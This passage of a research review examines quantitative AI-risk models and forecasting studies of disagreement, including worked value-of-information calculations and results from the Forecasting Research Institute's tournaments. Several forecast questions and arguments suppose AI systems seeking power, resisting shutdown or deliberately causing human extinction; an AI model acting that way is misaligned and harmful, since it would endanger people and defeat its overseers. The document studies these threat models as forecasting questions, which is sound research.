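The choice of steps affects both the disagreements a model reveals and the probability it produces. When Bates searched for models of AI risk that gave probabilities for every step, he found eleven, and ten of them were reviewers' figures for Carlsmith's six premises. The reviewers' numbers varied a great deal, but they all used a structure that one person had written. Comparing the eleven models shows where the reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith's premises, but very little about which steps they would have chosen themselves. Bates noted that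 all eleven assume a single advanced AI, though people who contain the first dangerous system may still have to contain the next.

A conjunctive diagram also prompts readers to think of reasons why each step might not happen, but not of other ways the same disaster could come about. Such structural choices can change the estimate considerably. A later essay on structural assumptions dropped the assumption that events come in a fixed order, so that either an AI catastrophe or a solution to alignment could come first, and the estimated risk fell by about a third. Comparing percentages would not have revealed this effect, because it had nothing to do with anybody's confidence in a premise.

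*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* defends its modelling on the ground that other people can inspect it. It counts a model as transparent only if people who know the subject can see what it calculates and assumes, even if they are not programmers. By this standard, an intuition written down as a premise is better than one kept private, because a critic can find it and attack it.

The disputes in this section largely support them. Bates published his spreadsheet and method. In the comments on the essay, a reader proposed a test of its weakest assumption, and Bates ran it. The MIRI researcher could object to each of Bentham's Bulldog's stages, and Bentham's Bulldog accepted some of the corrections. Nobody could have examined a bare 1.6% or 2.6% this way. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should publish a clear explanation of their process and evidence.

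But all of these critics read the whole argument, and most of them knew the subject well. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about officials, who are more likely to hear the total in a briefing than to read the model. The written assumptions help those officials only if somebody else has already challenged them and reported the results. The critics also found it easier to address the steps the model included than those it left out. It took a separate essay to question the order of events, and the second model that would have tested Carlsmith's framing was still only a proposal.

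## How to measure whether a question is a crux

Supporters of risk models have mostly used diagrams and lists of disputed steps to argue that the models find cruxes. Testing that claim requires a score that separates questions whose answers would change people's minds from questions that are merely controversial. The Forecasting Research Institute devised two such scores, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their belief. Value of discrimination is how much two people should expect the answer to change the gap between their beliefs.

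### Value of information

Suppose Dora puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain warning event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 20% if it did. Her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10%, so if the event doesn't happen she should lower her estimate to (10% − 30% × 20%) / 70%, or about 5.7%.

One way to score the question is by how far her estimate would move, which is 6 percentage points on average. But on that scale, a question that might take someone from 0.1% to 2% would hardly count, although it would multiply the estimate by twenty. The institute instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new probability p from an old probability q is:

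D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is how much a forecaster who moves from q to p should expect to improve her logarithmic score, assuming that p is right. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the value of information is the average divergence over the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

| Answer | Probability | Dora's new estimate | Divergence from 10% | Probability × divergence |
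|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 30% | 20% | 0.0444 | 0.0133 |
| It doesn't happen | 70% | 5.7% | 0.0119 | 0.0083 |
| Value of information | | | | 0.0216 |

To interpret the 0.0216, Dora needs to compare it with what she would gain on average from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. There is a 10% chance that she would learn that it will, a gain of ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30, and a 90% chance that she would learn that it won't, a gain of ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105. The average gain is 0.325, so the question about the warning event would give her 0.0216 / 0.325, or about 6.7%, of the information that certainty would. Nearly two-fifths of the 0.0216 comes from the case in which no warning event happens, because years without one would also change her estimate.

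A question about a terrible event can have no value of information. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the probability of AI doom at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate of doom would be 3% whether or not this happened, so both divergences are zero and so is the value of information.

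Dividing by the maximum matters most for people who are nearly certain. McCaslin and colleagues describe Adeeb, who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million. If he is consistent, he must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will learn something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. Every question therefore has a tiny raw value for him, and comparing his raw values with Dora's would mostly show that he is more confident than she is.

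### Value of discrimination

Frank puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%. He agrees with Dora that the warning event has a 30% chance of happening. He would move to 2% if it happened and to 0.57% if it didn't. The question is worth 6.7% of the maximum to Dora and about 3.5% to Frank, so it would inform both of them. But the gap between them, now 9 percentage points, would grow to 18 if the event happened and shrink to 5.1 if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of the event, the average gap would still be 9 points.

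The institute measures the gap with the same divergence. It adds together what each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right:

Gap(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = Gap now − [w × Gap if C + (1 − w) × Gap if not C]

Here a and b are the two people's probabilities for U, and w is a compromise between their probabilities for C. The institute calculates w as the geometric mean of their odds. If one person gives C 48% and the other gives it 3%, for example, w is about 14%. A positive result means they should expect to end up closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues call such a question a convergent crux, and they call a question that should drive people further apart a divergent crux.

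The table compares the warning event with a second question. Dora and Frank agree on what the answer to the second question would mean, but disagree on what it will be.

| | Warning event | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Dora's probability of a yes | 30% | 48% |
| Frank's probability of a yes | 30% | 3% |
| Dora's estimate of catastrophe after a yes, or a no | 20%, 5.7% | 20.4%, 0.4% |
| Frank's estimate of catastrophe after a yes, or a no | 2%, 0.57% | 20.4%, 0.4% |
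| Value of information to Dora, as a share of the maximum | 6.7% | 21% |
| Value of information to Frank, as a share of the maximum | 3.5% | 28% |
| Share of their gap that the answer should remove | −2% | 100% |

By the institute's measure, the warning event should widen the gap slightly. Answering the second question would close it, because both sides would then have the same estimate.

The warning event fails because Dora and Frank agree about how likely it is. When two people with consistent estimates agree on an event's probability, they can't expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer on average, however much it would move either of them. Each person's possible future estimates average out to their present one, and because both use the same weights, the difference between them also averages out to the present difference. If one of the answers would reverse which of them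 has the higher estimate, the average gap is larger than today's. The average divergence can't be smaller than today's either, because divergence is a convex function. To narrow their gap, Dora and Frank need a question whose answers they assign different probabilities, so that one of them will be more surprised than the other.

A disputed node in a diagram isn't necessarily a crux, as Ann and Ben's wide disagreement over Carlsmith's sixth premise showed. But if two people agree on a node's probability, learning the answer can't be expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates. Even the best questions may not narrow it much. In the institute's project with concerned people and sceptics, learning the answer to the strongest convergent crux should remove only about 5% of the median pair's gap.

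### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues used value of information to test whether expert interviews yield better questions than those already on forecasting websites. They asked each expert for a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network in which every variable is an event that may or may not happen. The final event, U, was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

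Most of the 21 experts worked on AI safety or governance, and most of the others came from related fields such as machine learning. The researchers found the experts through their funder and their own networks. Thirteen experts put the probability of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the researchers also interviewed three superforecasters with lower estimates.

Each interview took about an hour. The expert gave a probability for U, then suggested events that would greatly raise it if they happened by an early date, usually 2030. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The expert chose the best one, described it in more detail, and gave a new probability for U, assuming the event had happened. The expert then repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.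 Many experts said the format made them think in new ways.

The experts' answers were usually too vague to score, so a team of writers turned them into questions with definite conditions. One expert had imagined AI systems locking many people out of control over their lives in some important administrative domain. The finished question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as keeping at least 1% of the population from their money for a year or stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

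#### How the forecasters rated the questions

The 75 questions were too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the probability of extinction below 1%, first spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. From these ratings the researchers kept 11 questions, including two picked at random from the bottom half as a check. They then added two popular questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

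The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions, estimating the probability of C and of U given C. Eleven concerned experts each answered three or six of the questions, chosen at random, so only four to six experts rated each one. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters rated eight more questions from forecasting websites and two interview questions eliminated in the first round.

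The table gives the average value of information for some of the highest-scoring questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
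| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, with few signs of safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
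| Machines match human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The experts learned most from questions about whether anyone can align advanced AI, while the superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms. If no aligned system exists by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction by half on average, and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned general AI as a sign that there would be no general AI. Value of information doesn't show the direction of an update, so a high score from both groups wouldn't reveal a difference like this.

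A single answer could also decide a question's rank. The question about AI systems shutting people out averaged 3.55% of the maximum score among the superforecasters, mainly because of one respondent. He gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, an answer that scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the average would be about 0.5%, and the question would fall from second place to the middle of the list. The researchers kept such answers in the average because, in a small sample, one unusual person may represent a real faction. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference in average score between individual questions was statistically significant.

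The filter was also unreliable. One of the two questions picked at random from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods and services by themselves, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The people standing in for the experts apparently didn't know which questions would matter to the experts. Anyone who diagrams other people's disagreements without asking them risks the same mistake.

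#### Comparison with existing questions

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the website questions (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The highest-scoring website question, on whether researchers will solve the alignment of superintelligent AI by mid-2027, scored 0.28%. Questions about AI playing chess and making films scored almost zero.

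Without the one unusual respondent's answer, the 2030 interview questions would still average roughly six times as much as the website questions. But the comparison also favoured the interviews because the researchers had chosen most of their own questions for high preliminary ratings, partly from the same superforecasters, and the website questions for popularity. They acknowledged that the websites were not trying to find informative questions. A stricter test would filter the websites' 265 or so AI questions the same way. The result still shows that popularity is a poor guide to what would change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

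The interviews also covered subjects that received less attention on the websites. Alignment and harm from AI each made up 20% of the interview set's topics, compared with 12% and 7% on the websites. A team member compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with existing website questions and found that only two were already entirely or mostly captured.

#### Putting the questions in one tree

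Rating questions separately is not enough to build a tree, because their answers may give overlapping information. If two events would make someone more worried for the same reason, the second adds little after the first. Seven superforecasters therefore gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions, and a probability of extinction given each combination.

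The researchers published a simplified version with two of the four events: cheap extinction-level pathogens, and mass deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response. The forecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen. If both did, their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. If all four events happened, the estimate would rise about elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall by 70%.

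The starting estimate had risen from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94%, because two superforecasters had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether recent events or thinking through the combinations had caused the increase. If thinking through the combinations caused it, then asking people about cruxes changes the estimates that the cruxes are supposed to explain.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life than if they didn't. This puzzled one reader, who pointed out that such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful response. In its other project, which had many of the same experts,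 the concerned group would have lowered its estimate after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage, largely because these might frighten governments into acting. A diagram with a single box for "warning events" would therefore combine events that move the same people's estimates in opposite directions.

All these scores rest on what people say they would think. McCaslin and colleagues proposed asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their estimates move as predicted. In August 2024 they opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasting on Metaculus, which could show whether the scores hold up with more than a few respondents.

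### What the scores need from a model

Both scores require everyone to give a probability for the same final event. The conditional-trees study counted only a fall in population below 5,000, while the institute's project with sceptics also counted a collapse of civilisation lasting a million years. Carlsmith's final event is the permanent loss of human power, which people might survive in large numbers. So a question may score differently under different definitions.

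The scores also require conditional probabilities, which an explicit model can supply. In a conjunctive model, the probability of catastrophe falls to zero if a premise is false, and is divided by that premise's probability if the premise is true. If Carlsmith treated his six premises as the only route to catastrophe, learning whether the first is true would take his estimate to either 7.9% or zero, and would score about 11% of the maximum. Learning whether the first four premises all hold, which would mean that AI does a trillion dollars of damage, would take his estimate to either 38% or zero, and would score about 56%.

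By that measure the fourth premise is a far better crux than the first, but we would only learn that it is true after a trillion-dollar disaster, which is very late. The experts in the conditional-trees study faced the same trade-off between informative questions and early answers. Their questions for 2050 to 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030.

People who value diagrams more than probabilities therefore still need probabilities to show that a diagram has found a crux. Cottier and Shah's map has no probabilities, so it can show that two researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will act like an agent, but not how much learning the answer would change either one's mind. So the evidence that diagrams find cruxes depends on the same kind of guesses that critics distrust in overall risk estimates.

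Conditional probabilities may be harder to state than totals. Many of the forecasters at first gave answers that implied the crux and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. Dora would make this mistake if she said 40% instead of 20%, since 30% × 40% is 12%, more than her total of 10%. The survey prompted people to correct such answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues noted that researchers don't know how accurate conditional forecasts are.

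### People who think in different variables

Even with good probabilities, two people may not share the variables that a score is about. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly Hickman (2025) objected to comparing people by asking them all the same conditional questions, because people who disagree often think with different basic concepts. The institute had done roughly this in its project with concerned people and sceptics, which Hickman had worked on.

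Her example has two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice, and two questions about how well a government would handle two different crises. Arjun thinks both depend on general institutional competence, so once he knows how the government handled the first crisis, he learns almost nothing new from the second. Bernice thinks the two abilities are separate, so both questions matter to her. Scoring each question alone might give both questions high scores for both forecasters and miss this difference. Asking about combinations of answers, as McCaslin and colleagues did with four questions, would reveal it, but only for variables already in the tree.

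Hickman proposed that two people each draw their own tree and then forecast on the other's tree. They could then discuss whether they disagree about the probability of an event, how much it matters, or which events go together. She would also treat inconsistent forecasts as informative. If someone starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and finds that the new figures imply 13%, she would conclude that the exercise clarified something.

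That choice can distort the scores. Suppose someone says 10% at first and then gives 13% for both answers to a question. The answer makes no difference to her, like Eve's cyberattack, but the formula still gives the question about 1.4% of the maximum score, the same as the pathogen question got from the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this by asking only for P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), which together determine P(U | not C).

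Hickman's objection matters more for value of discrimination than for value of information. Anybody can calculate a question's value of information using their own variables, but value of discrimination requires two people to put probabilities on the same event. Arjun can usually put a probability on an event from Bernice's tree, but if that event plays no part in his thinking, he may report that it wouldn't change his view, and the score won't show what would change it.

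Hickman and a colleague tried a small part of the idea in a 2023 session at Manifest, a forecasting conference. Half the room wrote crux questions for a hard forecast, such as the share of married couples worldwide who will be of the same sex in 2050, and the other half rated them without knowing who had written them. On average, the raters found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than the human ones. Hickman stressed that the test was small, and it covered only how to write questions, so it did not show whether exchanging trees helps people understand each other.

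### Tracing disagreements without probabilities

Another way to avoid imposing one set of variables is to start from what people have already said. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. The models split each argument into premises of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They also supplied premises that a speaker had left unstated, assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one of these added premises.

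For each pair of opposing arguments, the models looked for claims that could not both be true. They labelled a disagreement as a root if it stood by itself, and as derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another. A root is close to a double crux, but the models, rather than the speakers, judge which disagreements are roots.

The researchers illustrated the method with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the dangers overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. LeCun had argued, for instance, that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems, as spam filters block junk mail, while Yampolskiy had argued that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable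 and agree about the current state of the technology. Their root disagreements were over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Across the podcast, disagreements about existential risk and about jobs came mainly from causal premises and forecasts. Arguments about AI and human relationships depended more on values and definitions, such as what counts as genuine human connection. The models classified 82% of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk as contradictory, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for relationships.

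The method's results bear a fairly loose resemblance to those of the institute's months of work with concerned people and sceptics, although Koçak and colleagues argued that it gives an observer much the same map without needing anyone's cooperation. Both found that disputes about AI risk are mostly over forecasts and causes rather than morals, but the institute's project also produced specific questions with dates and conditions. People disagree about how fast AI will improve, for example, but someone would still have to turn that disagreement into a question that could resolve.

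The checks on the method were also limited. Two human coders reviewed the extracted arguments for 30 speakers, which tests whether the models represented the arguments correctly but not whether settling a root disagreement would change a speaker's conclusion. Koçak and colleagues say that they analysed the reasons people express, which may differ from the reasons that convinced them.

A list of causal disagreements doesn't show how much each one matters. LeCun and Yampolskiy might differ widely over whether people could recover from an AI failure, yet learning the answer might not change either man's view of the risk much, because each has other arguments for his conclusion. To find out, someone would have to write a precise yes-or-no question about recovery and ask both men how likely a yes is and how risky they would think AI is after each answer.

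## Whether participants changed their beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI to argue for weeks or months. Most participants' probabilities hardly changed between the start and the end.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They were either superforecasters or experts in one of these dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in one account, but reversed the numbers in a social media post (2025). The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

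*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters had substantially changed the other group's beliefs. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so their short-term forecasts did not explain the gap.

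Some readers blamed the tournament for the continued disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months' discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. One participant recalled that team discussion had tailed off. Another had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He admitted that he had been unprepared to explain his own view that AI was underrated, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the two sides closer.

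### Eight weeks in 2023

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, in the project with concerned people and sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger 2025, in the journal *Risk Analysis*) describes the project, and the 2024 report by Rosenberg and colleagues gives the details.

The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

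The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and other material on AI risk. They could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

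The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell.

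Even in the concerned group, the sceptics caused little of the change. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six said they had changed their forecasts because of responses of this kind. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had thought harder about regulation, which the project may have encouraged. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think that a takeover people survive was more likely than a catastrophe as the project defined it, and one gave no reason.

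Some convergence was likely even if the project had no effect, because people chosen for their extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. The project had no comparison group of similar people who spent the eight weeks on something else, so nobody can say how much of the five-point fall the project caused.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining disagreement: the groups might misunderstand each other, expect different events by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or disagree about matters more basic than AI.

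### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, a survey asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The table uses the institute's summaries to compare the arguments each group made for its own position with those its opponents attributed to it.

| Argument | Made by | In the other group's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for people to die out by 2100 | Sceptics | Yes |
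| Killing everybody is hard | Sceptics | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Sceptics | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Sceptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | Sceptics | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Sceptics | No |
| Many things would have to go right for people to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something so new | Concerned | Yes |
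| Progress is fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to align advanced AI | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Nine of the twelve match. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the argument that survival needs many things to go right. The concerned group's summary leaves out timing, which turned out to be one of the main sources of the disagreement. These omissions don't prove that either group misunderstood the other, because the survey asked for only three arguments a side. In individual answers, at least two concerned participants said the sceptics had a good point about how slowly companies adopt new technology.

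Most participants, including seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants, were satisfied with their opponents. Some complained that the other side had misunderstood them, but the institute did not ask everyone about this.

Rosenberg and colleagues described the evidence against the misunderstanding explanation as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer. The project showed that 80 hours of reading and argument can leave a well-informed person's estimate unchanged, but it didn't test longer or more intensive work. The institute wondered whether meeting in person, or working in smaller groups with help from researchers, would have had more effect.

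### The search for cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four others. The table shows the medians for some of the results, with each question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Sceptics' probability of a yes | Concerned group's probability of a yes | Value to sceptics | Value to concerned |
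|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous autonomous capabilities | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Forecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
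| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a clear example of a disputed node that is not a crux. The groups were 70 points apart on whether the government would require testing, but the answer would not have changed the median estimate of risk in either group. The same was true of five other questions, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether AI risk would become a party-political issue.

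For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic would ignore the five alignment researchers. The concerned group would learn something from both, though much more from the alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants expected people with good judgement to have a reason for changing their minds, and were not planning to copy their peers. The groups' other most informative questions did not overlap. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technology and real cases of AI systems seeking power.

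The question about METR was the best one for bringing the groups together. The institute used two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, as the typical pair of opponents.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
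| Risk estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The question counts as a convergent crux only because a no would reassure Yael and both think a no is more likely. The institute's compromise probability for a yes is about 22%. The institute reports that the expected gap shrinks by 5.35% on its measure of disagreement, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point.

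After either answer to the crux, the two sides would move in the same direction as each other but by different amounts, so they would not meet in the middle as people often imagine.

Questions were more informative when each participant could choose their own. At least half of each group had a question worth 5% or more of the maximum, but these questions differed from person to person. The alignment researchers' opinions, which the concerned group found so informative, should widen the typical gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic by about 10%. Both groups think the researchers probably won't become less worried, in which case the concerned participant's estimate goes up and the sceptic's stays the same.

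#### Why there may be no strong single crux

Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped for better questions and invited readers to suggest some. But they remarked that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer together, because if one existed, "they would already disagree less."

The remark is plausible, but it isn't a rule of probability, because the second question in the example of Dora and Frank would have closed their gap completely. For two people who put the risk at 25% and 0.1%, though, such a question would have to be about something observable within a few years. Their probabilities for it would have to differ by a factor of at least 250, and they would have to agree completely about what it meant for the risk.

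The groups were far from this on the METR question. Their median probabilities of a yes differed by a factor of 25. After a yes, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. The groups therefore disagree about what the evidence would mean as well as what will happen, and learning the answer would leave most of their disagreement in place.

Several weaker questions might be more informative together than any one of them alone. But unlike in the conditional-trees study, the institute did not ask for forecasts on combinations of answers, and the questions overlap too much for their separate scores to be added up.

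### Disagreement about the next thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

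The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still require people and that AI's physical skills would lag behind its mental ones. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group put the chance at 4%.

Participants' views were closest on the wider set of bad outcomes that Karger cited, over a thousand years. The medians for shorter periods show where they differed.

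| When a bad outcome from AI first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The figures support Karger's view that timing matters a great deal. The wider definition matters too, because even before 2100 the two groups' estimates under it are within a factor of five of each other, while their estimates for existential catastrophe alone differed by a factor of more than 150 at the end of the project. Many of the sceptics' bad futures involve a fall in wellbeing or a disaster from which people recover.

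Differences over timing and definitions do not fully explain the disagreement about whether AI would kill most people. The institute asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. The sceptics' objection that a few people would survive in remote places does not apply to this question, but the concerned group still put the probability at 32% and the sceptics at 1%. The widest relative gap was over AI deliberately causing extinction without human direction, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%. Sceptics agreed that an AI might develop goals that would lead it to kill people, but saw no strong reason to expect those goals.

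Even when participants agreed on whether an event would happen, they sometimes disagreed about what it would imply for AI risk. They spent a long time on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this 43% and the sceptics 2%, and it was the most informative question for the concerned group. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Some argued that growth that fast must mean AI systems were under control, and others that AI powerful enough to cause it would be dangerous. The concerned group was itself split six to five. A model with an arrow from economic growth to catastrophe would have to let users decide whether growth raises or lowers the risk.

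### Distrust of long arguments

The remaining explanation was a difference in outlook. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. To the sceptics, it was that something would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and to the concerned group, it was that people would remain safe alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

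Participants also described the difference in terms of conjunctive and disjunctive models. One concerned participant said that the sceptics list what must go wrong for people to die out, while his own side lists what must go right for them to survive. Three sceptics named the long chain of necessary steps as their main disagreement with the other group. The choice of framing thus divided people who had spent weeks on the question.

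An explicit risk model seems unlikely to persuade the sceptics, because it is the kind of argument they distrusted. They doubted that much can be learned about the future from theories with several logical steps, and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. Splitting such an argument into more steps, each with its own probability, would not make it less theoretical.

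Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether the distrust was justified. One thought it could arise just because sceptics can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while the concerned need several steps to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that this did not help the concerned, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever has to make them. He thought the argument's failure to move people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2% was a strong sign against it. He also pointed out that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, which might bias them.

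A third possibility is that the concerned participants use long theoretical arguments only about AI. If so, the two groups' disagreement would not reflect a general difference in outlook, and a sceptic could reasonably suspect special pleading. Testing this would mean asking the same people about a similar dispute on another subject, which the institute listed as a future project.

### Conditional forecasts without a diagram

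The participants searched for cruxes, but they did not build or work through a diagram, and nobody asked them to agree on a list of steps. The project is therefore evidence about long discussion and organised crux-finding, but only indirect evidence about explicit risk models.

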